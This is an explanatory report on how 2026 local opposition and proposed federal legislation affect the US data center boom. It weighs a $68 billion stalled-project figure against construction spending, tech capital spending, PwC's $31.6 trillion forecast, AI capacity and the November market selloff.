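Some Republicans want to protect local control. Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (Barrett, 2026), which would prohibit the federal government from preempting state and local decisions about data centers on non-federal land. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on August 20, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10119* (2026). It wouldn't help Boulder City, because the disputed land there is federal.

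### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want Congress to stop data center construction nationwide. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers data centers of any size used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers those above 20 MW that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

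Construction and upgrades could not begin or continue until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- affected communities can approve or reject them;
- they create union jobs.

A law would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill would be much stricter than New York's pause because it has no end date and would stop projects already under construction. It would ban exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, apparently to keep companies from building abroad instead.

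Only some of the conditions for lifting the moratorium concern local harm. Even if a developer paid all its costs and satisfied every neighbor, the moratorium would remain until Congress also regulated AI products. That requirement makes the bill attractive to people who object to AI itself, but harder to pass than a law about electricity bills or water.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their proposed moratorium on AI data centers in March 2026. At the time, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). That month, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that none of the bills to restrict data centers had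 got past introduction.

The moratorium relies on much the same untested power as a federal law overriding local bans would. If the courts let Congress block data centers that towns want, they would find it harder to strike down a law that overrides local bans.

### After the midterms

A week after the November elections, in which voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that Trump already had the legal tools to override state moratoriums and should use them quickly. An order overriding the moratoriums would almost certainly face a lawsuit, because a president generally needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to displace state law.

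In late November, cities in San Diego County were still restricting data centers while Trump insisted that companies build them in America. In *San Diego cities push back on data centers*, Goldwasser (2026) reported a political scientist's view that local action has limits.

Barrett's bill and the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. If they expire, their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

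## How large is $68 billion beside the whole data center boom?

The $68 billion equals about two thirds of a year's US spending on data center buildings at the October 2026 rate, and about 9% of what four technology companies plan to spend this year on buildings, servers and other equipment. The $68 billion is the full planned value of projects that developers would have built over many years, so neither figure is the share of the boom that local opposition stopped.

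### Four measures of the boom

The Census Bureau estimates how much builders spend on data centers each month. Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reported an annual rate of $85 billion for August, up 73% in a year and excluding the servers and racks inside. By October the rate had reached $105.2 billion, according to Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. An annual rate is one month's seasonally adjusted spending multiplied by 12, so builders spent about $8.8 billion in October itself. Spending had risen for 11 months in a row and was more than twice what the country spent on ordinary offices.

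ConstructConnect, a construction data company, instead counts a project's whole construction value in the month it breaks ground. By that measure, developers started $81.5 billion of data centers from January to June, more than the $72.5 billion they started in all of 2025 (Guckes and Bell (2026), *August 2026 Data Center Report*). Starts fell from $22.3 billion in June to $2.7 billion in July, bringing the year's total through July to $84.1 billion (Guckes and Bell (2026), *September 2026 Data Center Report*). Monthly starts vary widely because one campus can outweigh everything else, as can happen in Data Center Watch's totals. ConstructConnect leaves the planned $100 billion Project Kestrel out of its near-term list because of its size. If opponents had stalled Kestrel in the second quarter, Data Center Watch's $68 billion would have been $168 billion.

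The largest technology companies' capital spending is much higher than $68 billion. After their third-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The total is worldwide and includes servers, which took about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. It also includes things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses.

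Capital spending also leaves out many data centers. Meta has agreed to put up 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and then rent them, so most of that money will never appear as Meta's capital spending. Other developers build for the same companies and own many of the stalled projects.

The $68 billion is harder to compare with the pipeline in gigawatts, because Data Center Watch's free material doesn't give the capacity of the 45 projects. The first-quarter cancellations Heatmap counted averaged about $12 million per megawatt ($41.7 billion for 3.5 GW). At that rate, $68 billion would correspond to about 5.7 GW. Wood Mackenzie counted 36 GW of new US plans in the first quarter, and requests for data centers in Texas had reached about 427 GW by August, though many are speculative.

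| Measure | Latest figure | What it covers | $68 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau construction spending | $105.2 billion a year (October) | Work done on US buildings, without servers | 65% |
| ConstructConnect starts | $84.1 billion (January–July) | Whole construction value of US projects that broke ground | 81% |
| Capital spending of four companies | $720–740 billion (2026) | Buildings, servers and other assets worldwide | 9% |
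| Wood Mackenzie's additions to US plans | 36 GW (January–March) | Newly planned capacity, much of it speculative | About 16%, at 5.7 GW |

### Why none of these percentages works

Suppose a developer plans to build a $10 billion campus over ten years. If residents delay it by one year, Data Center Watch adds $10 billion to the quarter's total. Construction spending falls by about $1 billion in the year work would have started, and the developer spends that money at the end instead. If the council refuses the project and the developer builds it in the next county, the total still includes the full $10 billion.

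Large campuses really do take this long. Tract planned to reach full capacity at its rejected site in Hanover County, Virginia, in 2034. If developers would have spent the $68 billion evenly over eight years, it would come to $8.5 billion a year, or 8% of the October construction rate instead of 65%. Even 8% would be too high if some of the projects are only late or move elsewhere. (Projects with no disclosed value push the other way.)

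Someone who wanted an alarming number could use the same data to compare the stalled projects with spending in that quarter. Peck quotes the industry economist Anirban Basu as saying that data center spending had grown by at least 8% a month for five months. If we work backward from October at that rate, builders spent at most about $18 billion on data centers between April and June. The stalled projects were worth $68 billion, almost four times as much.

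Construction starts look like the closest match to the $68 billion, since ConstructConnect and Data Center Watch both count a project's whole value at once. *May 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) puts first-quarter starts at $46.5 billion, which leaves about $35 billion for the second quarter, roughly half the value of the stalled projects. The projects that broke ground in the spring had mostly won their approvals months or years earlier, when opposition was weaker, and most of the stalled ones were probably not going to break ground in the spring anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show that opponents stop two dollars of investment for every dollar that goes ahead.

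Another problem is that some of the disclosed values may include the servers' chips. Estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large AI data centers, imply a cost of about $38 million per megawatt with chips (*AI data centers updates*). At that price, $68 billion would buy only 1.8 GW. The true capacity is probably closer to 5.7 GW, because Heatmap's figure of $12 million per megawatt suggests that most disclosed values exclude chips. However, this inference relies on another tracker's projects from a different quarter.

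A fair percentage would divide the value of the stalled projects by the full planned value of all US projects that were waiting for a decision between April and June, but nobody publishes that total.

### Where the $32 trillion comes from

Uko added in the headline about the second-quarter figures that data center investments were "reportedly still on track to hit $32 trillion by 2050". The forecast comes from PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050*, published on September 2, 2026. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, commissioned the modeling from Oxford Economics. An earlier Tom's Hardware story, *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050*, had rounded the number up.

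PwC's global forecast covers 46 countries and territories from 2026 to 2050, in dollars adjusted for inflation. PwC expects $15.1 trillion of the total, or 48%, to go to the United States, the only country included in Data Center Watch's $68 billion.

Over 25 years, $31.6 trillion averages about $1.26 trillion a year, of which the US share is about $600 billion. PwC expects the annual total to rise from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050.

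Most of that money would go toward replacing equipment. According to PwC's *data centre outlook*, servers and other computing equipment wear out or become obsolete every four to six years, so one building may need three to five sets over 20 years. Equipment's share of spending rises from 70% in 2026 to 93% in 2050, which implies that annual spending on buildings would fall from about $240 billion to about $126 billion.

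The modelers built the forecast in three steps:

1. They estimated how much computing each country would demand, from its economic growth and a curve for how quickly people and businesses adopt digital services. They converted world demand into megawatts.
2. They divided the megawatts among countries, using a statistical model with 11 variables and, up to 2030, the projects that developers have already planned.
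3. They multiplied the megawatts by the cost of buildings and equipment.

PwC's forecast depends heavily on demand for AI. It ranges from about $22 trillion if adoption is slow to about $50 trillion if adoption is fast, and PwC doesn't assign a probability to any scenario. The central forecast also assumes that chips move fairly freely between countries and that the trend in their prices doesn't change suddenly.

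PwC's forecast is a little under ten times the $3.29 trillion it gives for the internet boom of 1996–2001, so PwC exaggerates when it calls the total "orders of magnitude larger" than the cost of building the internet. The forecast also covers 25 years rather than six, which makes it only about 2.3 times as much per year.

### Does the forecast allow for local opposition?

PwC's forecast seems to account for opposition only indirectly. PwC lists "policy certainty and community consent" among five forces that decide where investment goes, and accepts that they can block projects the market expects. But the six model variables it names are electricity prices, power lost in transmission, the presence of big cloud companies, trade in semiconductors, exports of computing services and cybersecurity. None measures whether residents or councils will approve a data center. PwC's alternative scenarios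 cover AI adoption, export controls on chips and governments' wish to keep data at home, but not widespread local refusals.

PwC's forecast may partly reflect local opposition, if the modelers removed troubled projects from the list of planned ones. Planning limits also seem to affect the European forecast, since PwC says supply is already short in its central case for Europe and cites Amsterdam's 2025 ban on new data centers. For the United States, PwC counts helpful state policy as an advantage, but by the time it published the forecast, New York had paused permits and Texas had paused grid connections.

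The projects stalled in a single quarter can't confirm or refute a forecast like this. PwC's low and high cases differ by $28 trillion, about 400 times the second-quarter figure of $68 billion. That figure is 0.2% of $31.6 trillion, but 45% of what PwC expects the United States to spend in an average quarter. Both percentages have the same faults as the ones above.

Even if opponents permanently stopped $68 billion of investment in each of the 100 quarters to 2050, and none of it moved elsewhere, the world total would still be within PwC's range. The losses would come to $6.8 trillion, leaving $24.8 trillion.

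The loss could exceed $68 billion, because data centers that never open don't need chips. PwC estimates that each dollar of construction leads to about $12 of later spending on equipment. If the $68 billion is mostly for buildings, that ratio implies about $800 billion in equipment spending over the following decades. But a company that can't put its chips in one building will usually try to put them in another, so most of that spending would probably still happen.

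Calling a 19-day-old forecast "still on track" was also odd. If anything, spending is running ahead of it. Fitzgerald thinks the four big companies are likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, close to what PwC expects the whole world to spend in 2030.

### What do the stalls mean for AI computing capacity?

Data Center Watch's free material doesn't list the 45 projects, so outsiders can't work out how many would have run AI. Among projects whose disputes are public, those with a known AI user have mostly gone ahead or been delayed. Oracle and OpenAI's data center in Saline Township, Michigan, is under construction. Oracle's campus in New Mexico is delayed. A data center in Lyon Township, Michigan, reportedly for Anthropic, has conditional approval despite the campaign to recall the township board.

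News accounts of two of the biggest projects that ended, the Digital Gateway in Virginia and Tract's campus in Hanover County, name the developers but no company that would have used the computers. This fits the view that opposition mostly stops projects without a committed customer, but it's weak evidence. Tenants often stay secret until late in a project, and the tenant of a project that fails early may never become public. Epoch AI marks Meta as only the speculative user of even QTS's large site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

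Large AI sites that already had their approvals kept growing through the fall. Epoch AI recorded these additions between October 19 and November 5:

| Site | Power before | Power after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW | 1,037 MW |
| OpenAI, Stargate Abilene | 618 MW | 824 MW |
| Anthropic, Lake Mariner | 42 MW | 210 MW |
| Meta, Aiken | 69 MW | 129 MW |
| Meta, Los Lunas | 87 MW | 118 MW |

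Together the five sites gained about 590 MW in less than three weeks, with buildings and chips worth about $22 billion. Abilene reached the full size Epoch AI had projected. The projects that stalled in the second quarter would total 5.7 GW, about seven times the size of Abilene, so they would matter if developers had been about to build them all.

But Epoch AI's dataset covers sites that companies are building, and its recent entries reflect approvals from earlier years. It shows that opposition in 2026 hasn't stopped the current generation of AI data centers, but it can't show how many fewer will open in 2028 or 2029 because of that opposition.

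The effect by then depends on what happens to each project. If a 1 GW campus opens two years late, AI companies lose the use of 1 GW for two years. They can often install the chips elsewhere in the meantime, and the campus may open with newer, faster ones. If the chips sit in storage, a one-year wait uses up a sixth to a quarter of their useful life.

Relocation within the United States also delays a project, since the developer has to find land and power again, but the country eventually gets the capacity. If the project moves abroad, the United States loses that capacity, though the company still gets it. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said in November that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the country (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). She has an interest in saying so, because the claim could help persuade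 American officials to approve more data centers.

Forecasts for the next few years still show rapid growth. Morales (2026) reported in *US data center capacity set to nearly double by 2028* that capacity would nearly triple if sites at risk of delay also opened on time. About half of the planned growth therefore depends on sites that might be late, for whatever reason. Morales also reported that the effects of bans and moratoriums would take years to appear. Basu likewise expects already approved projects to sustain construction for "the next few quarters".

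In August, the bank UBS similarly thought that construction was unlikely to stop but that residents' concerns would change how the industry builds (TMTPost, *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆*). After the November elections, its analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity that the United States is expected to add in 2028 (Mawson, 2026, *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*). That capacity may still open on time, so the 30% is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

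### Why investors worried in November

On November 5, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. The seven largest technology companies lost about $1 trillion in combined market value, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). Investors feared that Democratic victories would slow data center construction. Prices recovered only a small part of the loss the next day.

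Investors had known about the stalled projects for months. The election added the prospect of statewide limits in the states where developers most want to build. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who will succeed Greg Abbott as governor of Texas, campaigned on an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Skeptics of further construction also won in Ohio and Georgia. A Texas moratorium could affect far more capacity than the 45 projects Data Center Watch counted, though Hinojosa may have difficulty imposing one.

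The analyst Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology companies, told clients that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States, or at least 80 to 100 projects, would now be dropped, Oreskovic reported. Up to 20% could face a much longer regulatory process. Ives still expected the big companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thought growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. He made these estimates before the newly elected officials had taken office.

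The losses fit a fear that fewer data centers will be built, which would cut suppliers' sales but leave their customers with more cash. Suppliers fell furthest on November 5, with the chipmakers Micron and AMD each down about 14%, while Microsoft lost 2.8% and Meta 3.4%. According to an investment manager Mawson quotes, AI infrastructure companies had fallen on the day after the election, while the big technology companies that pay for the data centers had risen.

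But local opposition was only one cause of the fall, and probably not the main one. Chip stocks had dropped 20% from their peak before the election, and the investment firms Invesco and State Street told clients that the trouble had started earlier, pointing to higher interest rates and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Shareholders of the four biggest spenders had good reason to worry. Fitzgerald calculated that the cash those companies had left after their investments had fallen by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. At that level, a shortage of money could slow construction even if every town approved its data center.
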